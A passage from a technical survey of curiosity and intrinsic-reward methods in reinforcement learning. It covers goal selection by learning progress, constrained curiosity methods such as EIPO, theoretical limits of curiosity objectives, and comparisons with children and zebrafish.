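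Even so, METRA can be more useful than DIAYN for handling objects. In the 2026 paper *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, METRA scored 0.81 at closing a box and 0.76 at pushing a coffee mug, while DIAYN scored 0.59 and 0.62. With the simulated cheetah, the two were close, at 681 points for METRA and 665 for DIAYN.

Other researchers try to control what a skill changes as well as how far it goes. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains each skill to change one feature of the environment and leave the rest alone. In the paper's test worlds, skills from an earlier method collected resources but damaged nearby cells on the way. Focused Skill Discovery's approach requires someone to divide the environment into meaningful features first, which is much easier in a small simulated world than with camera images.

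### Choosing what to practise

A skill label means nothing until training gives it a meaning. A self-set goal describes an outcome from the beginning, such as "the ball is in the box", so the agent can check whether it has succeeded. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer's group at Inria in France has developed many agents of this kind, which it calls autotelic. A typical goal-exploration process works as follows:

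1. The agent generates a goal, or picks one from a set of possible goals.
2. It estimates its learning progress on that goal, meaning how fast its success rate is changing.
3. It practises, choosing goals with high progress more often.
4. It records whether it succeeded, then updates its policy and its estimates.

The agent therefore spends little time on goals that are impossible or already mastered. Oudeyer's group reports that physical robots have learned to use tools this way in a few dozen hours.

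Progress is harder to measure when there are thousands of goals. If an agent has 25,000 goals and tests itself once on each after every 1,000 practice episodes, it spends 25 episodes on testing for every one on practice. If it instead uses only the results of its practice, it has no information about most goals and can't detect when practising one has made it better at another. A designer can group similar goals and track progress on each group, but must know in advance which goals are similar.

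Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a language model to make these estimates. The model reads a goal written in words, and a small network attached to it predicts the agent's chance of success, $C(g)$. The predictor trains on recent attempts and keeps older versions of itself. Its estimate of progress is the difference between its current prediction and an older one:

$$\widehat{ALP}(g) = \big|C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g)\big|$$

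Related goals have similar representations inside the language model, so success at growing one plant also raises the predictions for other plants. Because the formula ignores the sign of the difference, an agent also returns to goals it is starting to forget.

Suppose there are only four goals, and the agent chooses at random 20% of the time and in proportion to estimated progress otherwise:

| Goal | Earlier prediction | Current prediction | Progress | Chance of practising it |
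|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object (mastered) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 5% |
| Grow a plant (improving) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 69% |
| Pick up another object (being forgotten) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 21% |
| Grow a lion without water (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |

The researchers tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent needs water to grow plants, plants to grow herbivores, and herbivores to grow carnivores. Each goal combines an instruction with a set of available objects. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because a necessary object was missing. Another 16% required only picking something up, and 0.1%, or 25 goals, required growing a carnivore. An agent choosing goals at random would attempt to grow a carnivore about once in 1,000 episodes.

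The agent was a small language model with 248 million parameters, and it trained for 500,000 episodes in each of eight runs. With MAGELLAN, it reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category of possible goal. Neither random selection nor tracking each goal separately achieved this. A version that tracked expert-defined groups of goals learned even faster, but the researchers had put all the impossible goals into one group, which made them easy to avoid.

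On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predictions were wrong by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups. MAGELLAN's average error was much larger for carnivores, at 0.30. The agent that tracked goals separately had no records for new goals, so it predicted failure every time and had an average error of 0.53.

The researchers also replaced all the goals partway through training. If the agent had been making progress on carnivores, MAGELLAN recognised similar goals in the new set and the agent continued to improve. If it had not been making progress on anything, the estimates didn't help and it had to search at random. An agent can use learning progress to decide whether to continue with a goal, but not to identify a promising one before it has begun to improve.

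Gaven and colleagues caution against extending these results to the real world, since both the model and the game were small. The agent set its own goals only in the sense that it decided which ones to practise and when. People wrote the instructions and the test for success.

### Where could an agent's objectives come from?

In *Subjective functions* (2025), Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, asks how an agent could create its own objectives instead of receiving them. He describes two levels of decision. At the lower level, the agent pursues a goal $g$ and gets a reward of 1 for reaching it. At the upper level, it chooses the goal using what he calls a subjective function, which depends on the agent's own state as well as on the world.

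He wants this function to meet five criteria. It should lead the agent to cover a wide range of goals and move on quickly from those it has achieved. It should reuse calculations the agent already makes. It should be hard to cheat, since an agent that chooses its own rewards could decide that everything is rewarding. And it should not depend heavily on how the designer describes the agent's state.

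His candidate is expected prediction error. Let $V_g$ be the discounted reward that the agent will actually collect on average while pursuing a goal, and $\hat V_g$ the amount it expects. The prediction error at one step is

$$\delta_t = R_g(s_t) + \gamma \hat V_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_g(s_t)$$

Adding up the discounted errors makes each intermediate expectation cancel with the next. If the expectations stay fixed during the calculation, this leaves

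$$U_g(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \delta_t\right] = V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$$

Suppose a goal is five steps away, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the episode ends when the agent gets there. The actual value is $0.9^5$, or 0.59. If the agent expects 0.2, the goal has a subjective value of 0.39. Once the agent learns to expect 0.59, the subjective value is zero and the agent moves on. Deciding that everything is rewarding would not help the agent for long, because it would come to expect the rewards and the errors would disappear.

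Gershman compares this to children's play. In an experiment he cites, four- and five-year-olds asked to fetch a pencil usually took one within easy reach. When the researchers invited them to play a game to get one, they preferred pencils they had to jump for. The children chose a harder goal, but jumping was still an efficient way to reach it.

Using the formula in a machine raises two difficulties. First, the agent has no access to $V_g$, and its best estimate is normally $\hat V_g$, which would make the difference zero. It needs a second estimate, such as the older predictions that MAGELLAN keeps. Second, if the agent's estimate is 0.7 for a goal worth 0.59, the subjective value is −0.11 and the agent will tend to avoid the goal, although practice would correct the estimate. Gershman counts this avoidance in the theory's favour, because people also avoid information that might disappoint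 them, but it looks more like a flaw in a machine meant to explore. He tests no agents in the paper and describes the framework as "not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm."

Under the proposal, the designer no longer names the goals, but still chooses the rule for selecting them, the set of possible goals and how much to discount later rewards. In a more general version, the designer must also decide how to weight value against prediction error. Gershman acknowledges that, in a narrow technical sense, any subjective function is as good as any other. His five criteria must therefore come from outside the agent.

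Gershman also notes that we can rewrite any two-level problem as a single problem by including the agent's internal state in the description of the world. The subjective function then becomes an ordinary fixed objective in a larger problem, and someone still has to choose it. In living things, natural selection helps determine the objective. He points out that an animal that enjoyed falling off cliffs would not survive long, but a program faces no such test unless its designers build one.

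Designers can predict less about what an agent will try to do when they give it a rule for choosing goals instead of a specific goal. A designer who writes "reach the red door" knows what the agent will attempt, but under the rule "pursue goals that turn out better than you expect," the agent's choice depends on what it has already learned. Two identical agents following this rule could choose quite different goals if they have had different experiences.

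## Adding curiosity to a task without losing the task

Most people who train an agent want it to do a particular task, and they add curiosity only to help it learn how. But training on the sum of a task reward and a curiosity reward produces whatever behaviour makes the sum largest, and that behaviour may not accomplish the task.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. It has taken the route to the goal so often that it no longer gets a novelty bonus along the way. If it instead wandered through less familiar places for 100 steps, it would get a bonus of 0.02 at each step. Ignoring discounting, wandering gives a total reward of 2, more than the agent gets for reaching the goal, so it learns to wander.

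The bonus shrinks as the places become familiar, and once it averages less than 0.01 a step, the goal gives more reward. This can take a long time, and in some places it never happens. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) tested agents on a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom. An agent received a reward of 1 for every step it spent at the goal. Dots in the corridor changed position in every episode, so they kept producing a bonus. The dots distracted an agent with a bonus from random network distillation (RND), and it did worse than an agent trained on the task reward alone.

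### Why the usual repairs need tuning

The simplest fix is to give the bonus a smaller weight. In the first example, any bonus below 0.01 a step makes reaching the goal the better choice. But if the weight is too small, the agent may never find the goal, and a weight that suits a reward of 1 will be wrong for a task with a reward of 1,000. The right weight also depends on how the agent calculates novelty. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tuned two versions of pseudo-counts on the same game with the same learning algorithm, and the best weight was 0.1 for one and 0.0005 for the other.

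*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the best balance may change during training and from one state to another. If so, even a carefully tuned fixed weight is a compromise.

A designer can also lower the weight on the bonus over time. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reduces it at a constant rate to zero before training ends. This removes the conflict, but the designer has to guess how long exploration will take. If the bonus disappears before the agent has found the goal, the agent goes back to trying actions at random, and if it disappears too late, little training is left for the task.

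A third repair is to estimate future task reward and future bonuses separately, as Agent57 does. This makes both easier to learn, but the agent still needs a weight to combine the two estimates when it chooses an action.

### Novelty bonuses outside Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers had mostly developed novelty bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, and their experiments often used different learning algorithms and amounts of training. Ali Taïga's team at Mila and Google Brain therefore tested several bonuses under the same conditions on 60 Atari games. Every agent used Rainbow, a strong learning algorithm, and trained with sticky actions for 200 million frames.

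The team compared the bonuses with two simpler ways to explore. The first, called ε-greedy, usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but occasionally takes a random one. The agents with bonuses did this too, so the comparison shows what the bonus added. The second, noisy networks, adds random noise to the weights of the agent's neural network. These are the average scores in six of the games:

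| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts | RND | ICM | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar (hard to explore) | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Venture (hard to explore) | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Chopper Command (easy) | 12,578 | 12,133 | 2,675 | 11,595 | 9,556 |
| Seaquest (easy) | 16,045 | 27,028 | 11,821 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
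| Space Invaders (easy) | 4,172 | 2,229 | 3,232 | 4,936 | 9,719 |

The bonuses helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, although RND did no better there than the older pseudo-counts. In the other six games that researchers classed as hardest to explore, bonuses gave no clear advantage over ε-greedy. Across all 60 games, they raised some scores and lowered others by roughly as much. Only noisy networks improved on ε-greedy by a significant margin.

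One possible explanation was that the team had tuned every bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, which requires unusually heavy exploration. So they retuned pseudo-counts and RND on five other games. Scores rose in those five, but the overall conclusion did not change. Training for a billion frames didn't help much in the hard games either, though RND made some further progress in Montezuma's Revenge.

Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of the benefit of an exploration bonus. It stores past experience and can replay a rare but important event many times, so the agent can learn from the event without reaching it again. They also note that most of the hard games were labeled hard because an older algorithm had failed at them. In an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), they acknowledge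 that they used RND's bonus without the other techniques in the original RND system, some of which were critical to its high score.

RND did no better in later tests with a different learning algorithm, PPO. Chen and colleagues compared it with training on the task reward alone over 61 Atari games. They measured the probability of improvement, the chance that one method outscores another on a randomly chosen game. For RND it was 0.49, where 0.5 means that neither method has an advantage. Mahankali, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also found no consistent gain from RND over 57 games. Noisy networks did not consistently beat plain PPO either, so their earlier success may have depended on Rainbow.

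### A constraint that protects the task

Chen, Hong, Joni Pajarinen and Pulkit Agrawal wanted an agent to use curiosity only where it helps. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adds a constraint to the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi} J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi_E} J_E(\pi_E)$$

Here $J_{E+I}$ is the return from both rewards and $J_E$ is the return from the task reward alone. The agent may collect as much bonus as it can, but it must do as well at the task as the best policy that ignores the bonus. This rules out wandering in the earlier example, because wandering earns no task reward and a better policy earns 1.

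Caron and colleagues show that the ordinary sum of task and exploration rewards also corresponds to a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises task reward while exploring at least a certain amount. EIPO instead places the constraint on task performance.

Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains two policies. The task policy learns from the task reward alone and serves as the standard. The mixed policy learns from

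$$(1+\alpha)\,r^{\text{ext}} + r^{\text{int}}$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ is never negative, and a larger value makes the task count for more. Training repeats three steps:

1. The mixed policy acts, and the task policy learns from the resulting experience.
2. When this stops producing improvement, the policies swap roles, so the task policy acts and the mixed policy learns.
3. When the second step stops producing improvement too, the algorithm compares the two policies' task returns. It raises $\alpha$ if the mixed policy is doing worse and lowers it if the mixed policy is doing better.

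Suppose $\alpha$ starts at 0 and each adjustment equals half the difference in task return. The mixed policy wanders and gets a task return of 0, while the task policy gets 1. After three adjustments $\alpha$ is 1.5. The mixed policy's reward is now 2.5 for reaching the goal and still 2 for wandering, so it learns to go to the goal.

If neither policy has found any task reward, $\alpha$ has no effect because it multiplies zero, and the mixed policy follows the curiosity reward. When the mixed policy finds a task reward, the task policy can learn from that experience, which raises the standard the mixed policy must meet. However, one policy can learn from the other's experience only if they behave similarly, so the algorithm discourages large differences between them.

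On the map with moving dots, EIPO did better than both RND and training on the task alone. The multiplier fell during the first half-million steps, while the agent was searching. It rose after about a million steps, once the agent had found the goal.

In the Atari tests, which used RND as the bonus, EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating training on the task reward alone. It matched RND in Montezuma's Revenge and the task-only agent in James Bond, where RND did badly. Across the games where RND beat task-only training, EIPO's average score was slightly higher than RND's, but the uncertainty was far larger than the difference. EIPO therefore helps mainly by avoiding RND's losses in games where the bonus does harm.

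The researchers also tried several fixed weights for RND in a selection of games, and none worked consistently. Gradually reducing the bonus worked better than keeping it fixed, but EIPO had a 0.59 probability of beating that too. In most games $\alpha$ rose during training, which reduced curiosity as a decay schedule would. In a few games $\alpha$ fell, which increased curiosity, and a schedule that only reduces the bonus can't do that. One of these was Carnival, where the score jumped near the end of training as the agent became more curious.

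EIPO still has its own settings, such as the starting value of $\alpha$ and the size of each adjustment. The same values worked across all 61 games with RND as the bonus, but the gains were less consistent with ICM.

*Ensuring AI works with the right dose of curiosity*, an article from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, quotes two outside researchers. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, said that children balance exploration and reward "seamlessly" and called the work a step towards agents "(almost) as smart as children." Results from Atari games and simulated robots are weak evidence for that claim. Deepak Pathak, who had led the work on ICM, called the trade-off an important problem and wondered how such methods would do on real robots, which the 2022 paper doesn't answer.

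### Pursuing randomly drawn rewards

Agrawal's group at MIT later tried a method that does not measure novelty at all. In Random Latent Exploration (RLE), Mahankali and colleagues give the agent a different, randomly chosen reward in each episode:

1. At the start of an episode, the algorithm draws a random list of numbers $z$. In the Atari tests it contained eight numbers.
2. At each step, a network turns the agent's new state into a list of features $\phi(s)$ of the same length.
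3. The agent receives the task reward plus a multiple of $\phi(s)\cdot z$, which is the sum of the products of matching numbers.
4. The policy also receives $z$ as an input, so it can learn to behave differently for different draws.

Suppose a room has the features (0.6, −0.2). Being in that room adds 0.6 to the reward when $z$ is (1, 0) and subtracts 0.6 when $z$ is (−1, 0), so the reward can push the agent toward the room in one episode and away from it in another. METRA trains its features to measure distance, but RLE gets varied behaviour without that training.

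The random rewards should also conflict less with the task over time. In a single episode they may exceed the reward for reaching the goal, but over many episodes they are not consistently higher in any one place, while the task reward stays the same. For this reason, Mahankali and colleagues expect the policy to focus on the task late in training, though they offer no proof.

The first test of RLE used no task reward and took place on a 50 × 50 grid divided into four rooms with narrow openings. Plain PPO mostly stayed in the room where it started. RLE spread its visits across all four rooms, and RND and noisy networks also often got beyond the starting room.

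Across 57 Atari games, RLE had a better than even chance of beating plain PPO, noisy networks and RND, with the same settings in every game. But it didn't improve the score in Montezuma's Revenge, even with 200 million frames of training. Random rewards send the agent to varied places without indicating which ones it has missed, which may not be enough in a game that needs a long sequence of correct actions.

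The team also trained simulated robots on nine tasks. RLE outperformed PPO on most of them, with especially large gains on two in which a robot hand had to turn an object to a target position. RLE was more likely than RND to do better on a given task, but their average scores were about the same. When the researchers replaced RLE's rewards with random numbers unrelated to the agent's state, performance fell sharply, because those rewards gave the agent no particular states to aim for.

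### Letting people point the way

A person shown two pictures of a robot's surroundings can often tell which is closer to the desired result. Many systems learn a reward from such judgments, but an agent trained on that reward may learn to repeat people's mistakes. Marcel Torne, who led a project to avoid this, said in MIT News' *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* that an agent would take such a reward "too seriously."

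Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, use the judgments only to decide where the agent explores. In their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), a network called the goal selector learns a score $f(s)$ for how close each state is to the goal. It learns from people's choices by assuming that they prefer state $s_1$ to state $s_2$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{f(s_1)}}{e^{f(s_1)} + e^{f(s_2)}}$$

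The agent then returns to an earlier state and explores from there, as in Go-Explore, but it favours high-scoring states rather than seldom-visited ones. If three states have scores of 2, 1 and 0, HuGE might choose them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. An incorrect score therefore wastes some of the agent's time but does not stop it from exploring elsewhere.

The policy learns separately, through hindsight relabelling. After each attempt, the algorithm treats the states the agent reached as if they had been its goals and trains the policy to repeat the actions that led there. Suppose the goal is to open a cabinet, but people mistakenly prefer a picture of an open microwave. The agent will spend more time around the microwave and may learn to open it, but it will still learn that those actions open the microwave and not the cabinet.

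The researchers tested HuGE on six simulated tasks, including stacking blocks and navigating a maze, using computer-generated judgments instead of human ones. HuGE beat both novelty-based exploration and a method that used the judgments as a reward. When the judgments contained more errors, the agent took longer but still learned the task.

In a test with real people, 109 volunteers in 13 countries made 2,678 comparisons for a simulated kitchen task. Making 30 comparisons took less than two minutes on average. The agent learned better from the volunteers' comparisons than from the computer-generated judgments, perhaps because people noticed things that were not covered by the simple rule used to generate those judgments.

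Torne and colleagues also used HuGE to train a real robot arm. Picking up and placing an object took about 130 comparisons over 20 hours, and drawing took 150 over six hours. The team first gave the robot five demonstrations, so it did not learn from exploration alone. MIT News attributes the feedback for the real robots to the 109 volunteers, but the team's paper describes the volunteers' work only in the simulated kitchen.

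Separating guidance from success in this way requires a goal that the agent can recognise as a state, such as an open cabinet. It would be harder to use for a task like walking gracefully, where only people's judgments define success. In later work, the researchers taught a robot to undo its own results, for example by closing the cabinet, so that it could keep practising without a person resetting the scene.

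### Successors since 2025

No single method has replaced EIPO. Agrawal's group extended the idea in Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO). *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) applies HEPO to hand-designed hints, such as a reward for walking like a human. HEPO requires the agent to do at least as well at the task as a policy trained on the hints alone. Its two policies each collect half the data, so it doesn't need EIPO's rule for when to swap them or the extra settings that rule requires.

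HEPO improved on PPO in standard simulated robot tasks and could reach expert-level performance with rewards written by non-experts. But its constraint may work less well with curiosity. A policy trained only on novelty might earn almost no task reward, so the agent could satisfy the constraint by matching that policy and still do the task badly.

Other researchers want a mathematical guarantee that a bonus leaves the best policies for the task unchanged. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) provides one by later subtracting the bonuses the agent has collected. The wandering agent collects 2 during the episode and loses 2 at the end, so only reaching the goal affects its total.

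With discounting, however, a later penalty must be larger than the original bonus to cancel it. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 0.02 takes a penalty of 0.055 after 100 steps, but 463 after 1,000. Penalties of this size may help explain why such methods do poorly in long games. Forbes and colleagues tested this method, a variant that applies the penalty earlier, and the one that reduces the bonus to zero. None beat plain RND in Montezuma's Revenge.

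Their own method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only if it would alter which action is best. In the wandering example, it would cut the total bonus for wandering from 2 to just under 1, so the goal would remain the better choice. ADOPS did better than RND in Montezuma's Revenge. But it relies on the agent's own estimates of future reward, so in practice it can fail to protect the task when those estimates are wrong.

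Forbes and colleagues criticise EIPO for offering no proof that the best policies stay the same. Lee and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that such a proof doesn't show how good a policy the agent will find in limited training. The failures in Montezuma's Revenge support this argument, but ADOPS shows that a method designed to preserve the best policies can also learn well.

Newer methods give the agent several intrinsic rewards at once. Finding fixed weights for them by trial quickly becomes impractical, because five rewards with ten possible weights each make 100,000 combinations. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) therefore trains an agent to change the weights during an episode. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) instead trains a separate exploratory policy for each intrinsic reward. It then uses what those policies learn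 about the task to update a main policy, whose only objective is the task reward.

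## Curiosity objectives tested against an ideal explorer, people and animals

A curious agent may explore badly because its objective is flawed or because it is hard to train. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) separate these causes by assuming that training has succeeded, so the agent earns as much intrinsic reward as possible. They then ask whether it could have found out more by acting differently.

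### An alarm that may never ring

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings at all. On starting the machine, the agent must choose between two permanent modes:

- **Inspection** tells the agent at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and then leaves the display off.
- **Play** keeps the display on but never gives that answer. At each update, the agent chooses a digit by pressing a button, and the machine picks the colour at random.

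The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. It also knows in advance exactly how the display works, so it learns nothing by playing with the display.

The Stanford team compares two ways of acting by whether the records from one could replace the records from the other. An agent that chose inspection can produce a convincing record of play, because it can generate the display's output from the known rule and copy in what it heard from the alarm. An agent that chose play cannot produce a convincing record of inspection, because its records look the same whether an alarm that has been silent for a thousand steps will ring later or never. Any method of guessing will therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of those two cases.

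If the agent chooses inspection with probability $s$, its worst-case error in reproducing the inspection answer is

$$D = \frac{1-s}{2}$$

This is 0 for an agent that always inspects and 0.5 for one that never does. Waiting longer doesn't reduce the error, since the alarm could always ring later still. An ideal explorer therefore always inspects, but three familiar objectives favour play:

- **Visit counts:** the bonus is $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has already made the same observation. Over 100 steps, the bonuses add up to about 20 at most after inspection, when nearly every observation is the same, and about 30 in play mode. The team proves that with this bonus every best policy skips inspection in any run of 64 steps or more.
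- **Surprise:** both modes begin with 2 bits of surprise, because four observations are equally likely either way. After that, the random colour adds another bit at every update in play mode, while a blank display adds none.
- **Empowerment:** the agent controls the digit, so a working display gives it 1 bit of control at each update. A blank one gives it none.

The count bonus shrinks as the display becomes familiar, which would normally lead an agent to explore elsewhere. Here the bonus shrinks too late, because by then the agent can no longer inspect.

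The researchers found similar failures in other small examples. An agent rewarded for state entropy moves to an uninformative random state and stays there. In an environment with one unknown bit, even the best possible set of DIAYN skills reads the bit at most half the time.

### When information gain succeeds

Information gain favours inspection in any finite run, and in an endless run if later rewards count for less. But in an endless run where all rewards count equally, every policy earns the same total of 2 bits.

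This happens because waiting makes the agent almost certain that the alarm will never ring. It starts by giving that outcome a 50% chance, and it treats each extra step of delay as half as likely as the one before. After ten silent checks, it puts the chance of a later ring at about one in a thousand. Its average uncertainty keeps falling towards zero, so inspection adds nothing to the total in the long run. The alarm could still ring after any given wait, but the agent gives this too little probability to affect the average much.

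Rewards for changing one's beliefs can also fail in a simpler way, by giving an agent more for learning less. Suppose there are four unknown bits, which makes 16 equally likely worlds. The agent can either see all four bits at once or see only three of them, one at a time. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, the agent gets 1.875 for the full answer and 1 for each of the three partial answers, or 3 in total. Information gain doesn't have this problem, because the average gains from separate steps add up to the total reduction in uncertainty, which is 4 bits for the full answer and 3 for the partial answers together.

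Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain always ranks a strictly better explorer higher if there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and the agent gives every world a nonzero probability. If one policy can reproduce the records of all the others, only policies that can do this achieve the maximum total information gain. With infinitely many worlds, as in the alarm example, the proof needs further conditions.

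They also construct a score that works for any set of worlds by adding up the errors in reproducing other policies' records. No algorithm can calculate it in general. Planning with a simplified version gave lower errors than rewarding squared changes in belief on 18 of 22 small sets of worlds, and higher errors on two. In an earlier test with fewer targets, the simplified version never gave lower errors.

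These theorems all concern the best possible policies, so they don't predict what happens in a training run. An agent might learn a lot before settling in front of the display. It might also fail to measure information gain properly. When Mantiuk and colleagues gave an image-based agent an approximate reward for information gain, it fixated on walls that moved at random. That reward, like the one for Tinker and colleagues' robots, measured changes in belief about the current situation.

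Control also does not count toward the team's standard. A made-up record of the display is as good as a real one for judging what an agent has learned, but it is not as good if the agent will later need a working display.

### Six rewards in generated environments

An objective that fails in a specially designed machine may still do well in more ordinary environments. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) tested six intrinsic rewards in computer-generated environments made of corridors and rooms. In the main tests, each environment had 100 states. Some contained a "sink", a room that is easy to fall back into, like the starting point of a game in which the player keeps dying. Others contained a room with many exits or one in which actions had partly random results.

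The agents started with no knowledge of their environment and had 2,000 steps to explore it. They counted every transition they saw and used the counts to plan. The researchers scored them in three ways, then repeated the comparison in 135 further types of environment. They also placed an extrinsic reward somewhere in the environment to see whether exploring well by each measure had a practical use:

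| Measure of exploration | Best intrinsic reward on average | Situation in which the same reward did best |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting every state quickly | Information gain | Finding a reward that is there from the start |
| Predicting where each action leads | Information gain | Reaching a reward announced later |
| Visiting all states equally often | Novelty | Finding a reward that appears later without notice |

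Results varied widely between environments, which the averages don't show. An agent that seeks information gain tries every available action, which is a poor strategy when many actions lead back to a sink. Novelty works better in that case. In a maze with many branches, novelty went from one of the best rewards to one of the worst, because an agent heading for a rarely visited state may pass other branches without trying them. An equal mixture of novelty and information gain was close to the best in nearly every environment and on all three measures.

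Surprise also did well on the first two measures, despite its failure with the alarm. Most transitions in these environments are predictable once the agent has tried them, so it usually learns from early surprises. A surprise-seeking agent starts spending much of its time in the random room only later. Empowerment did badly throughout because, as in Mantiuk and colleagues' grid, untried places looked uncontrollable.

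Unlike people, these agents had perfect memories and replanned efficiently. Even so, the results suggest caution about experiments on human curiosity. Gruaz and colleagues point to one in which novelty best explained how people explored. Its environment had a sink and few branches, which favour novelty, so they recommend repeating the experiment in a maze with more branches.

### Children, adults and agents in the same game

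*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people with machines in a modified version of Crafter, a game in which players gather materials, make tools and try to stay alive. The Berkeley team recruited 24 adults and 51 children, and analysed data from 26 of the children, all at least eight years old. Each participant watched a short video about the controls and could then play for up to 20 minutes. Nobody told them what to aim for, and the screen showed no score.

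The researchers trained three kinds of agent, with 13 copies of each, for a million steps. Two kinds received intrinsic rewards, one for novelty at the edge of familiar territory and the other for state entropy. The third received an extrinsic reward for staying alive and unlocking the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe. Five scores measured exploration, including how much of the map a player covered and how many different achievements they unlocked.

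Adults beat the curious agents on every score, and beat the children on all but one. The agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar scores. This comparison favours the humans, because the agents had to learn from scratch what trees and tools were for, while 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft, which Crafter resembles.

The team then calculated three quantities from each person's play:

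- **Entropy** was high if the player had been in many different situations. A situation included the thing in front of the player and the contents of the player's inventory.
- **Empowerment** was high if the player had found many situations in which different actions led to different, predictable results.
- **Information gain** was high if the player kept trying combinations of situation and action that they had seldom tried before.

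Players who scored higher on entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements. Information gain was not related to achievements, perhaps because a player can gain plenty of information by trying actions that do nothing. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for variety (entropy) early on and for control (empowerment) later.

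I think this is weaker evidence about motives than it may appear. The game's achievements mark the important changes a player can cause, and a player who causes more of them will collect more kinds of items and find more actions that work. Entropy and empowerment would then rise even if the player only wanted to build a better pickaxe. The information gain measure was also rough, since it was based on the logarithm of how often a player had tried each action in each situation.

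The agent trained to increase state entropy ended with less of it than the other trained agents, by the researchers' measure. It maximised entropy in its own learned description of the game, which evidently did not match the one the researchers used.

Some participants talked to themselves while they played. Ten children spoke enough to analyse. Those who mentioned goals more often, as in "I need meat!", also unlocked more achievements per game (correlation 0.8). The adults didn't show this pattern. Ten children are too few to settle whether naming a goal helps, and the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.

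### A simulated playroom

Earlier comparisons with children were much looser. Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, put an agent in a simulated room with one or two simple objects. The agent could move around and push or twist objects within two metres. Its world model inferred the agent's actions from images, like the inverse model in ICM. A second network, the "self-model", learned to predict how large the world model's errors would be after each possible action, which is all that "self-aware" means in the title. The agent favoured actions with large predicted errors.

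The agent first learned how its own movements changed what it saw, and its prediction errors fell. It then turned to the objects, and the errors rose again because objects are harder to predict. By the end it was close enough to an object to act on it in 61.1% of frames, compared with 0.4% for an agent acting at random. With two objects in the room, an agent that predicted its errors 40 steps ahead learned to bring the objects together, while one that predicted only five steps ahead did not.

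Playing also improved the agent's vision. The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify 16 shapes from what the network had learned. It was right 28.5% of the time after curious play and 12.3% after random actions.

The order of these stages resembles infant development, but the team did not compare the agent with measurements of children. The companion paper *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2018) describes the work as a proof of principle rather than a full cognitive model. Many objectives could produce the same sequence, since any agent that prefers what it can't yet predict will probably master its own movement before it masters moving objects.

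### A zebrafish that gives up

Animals offer a stricter test, because researchers can compare a model with both an animal's behaviour and its brain activity. In *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (2025), Keller, Tornell and colleagues studied how larval zebrafish respond when swimming has no effect. In the original experiment, researchers held a fish's head still and showed it moving stripes that made it seem to drift backwards. The fish tried to swim, but this didn't change how the stripes moved. After a while it gave up, rested and later tried again.

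The Carnegie Mellon team's objective, 3M-Progress, uses two world models. One is a fixed memory of how swimming normally works. The other keeps learning from the present situation. The mismatch $\epsilon_t$ is the difference between their predictions, measured by KL divergence. The intrinsic reward is the distance between the current mismatch and its running average $\hat\epsilon_t$:

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = |\hat\epsilon_t - \epsilon_t|$$

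Suppose the mismatch is 1 when the trapped fish swims, because its memory predicts movement that doesn't happen, and 0 when it rests. After a long period of swimming, the running average might be 0.9. More swimming then earns a reward of 0.1 and resting earns 0.9, so the fish rests. Resting lowers the average, and once it is below 0.5, swimming earns more again. The memory never changes, so this reward does not fade as a reward for learning does.

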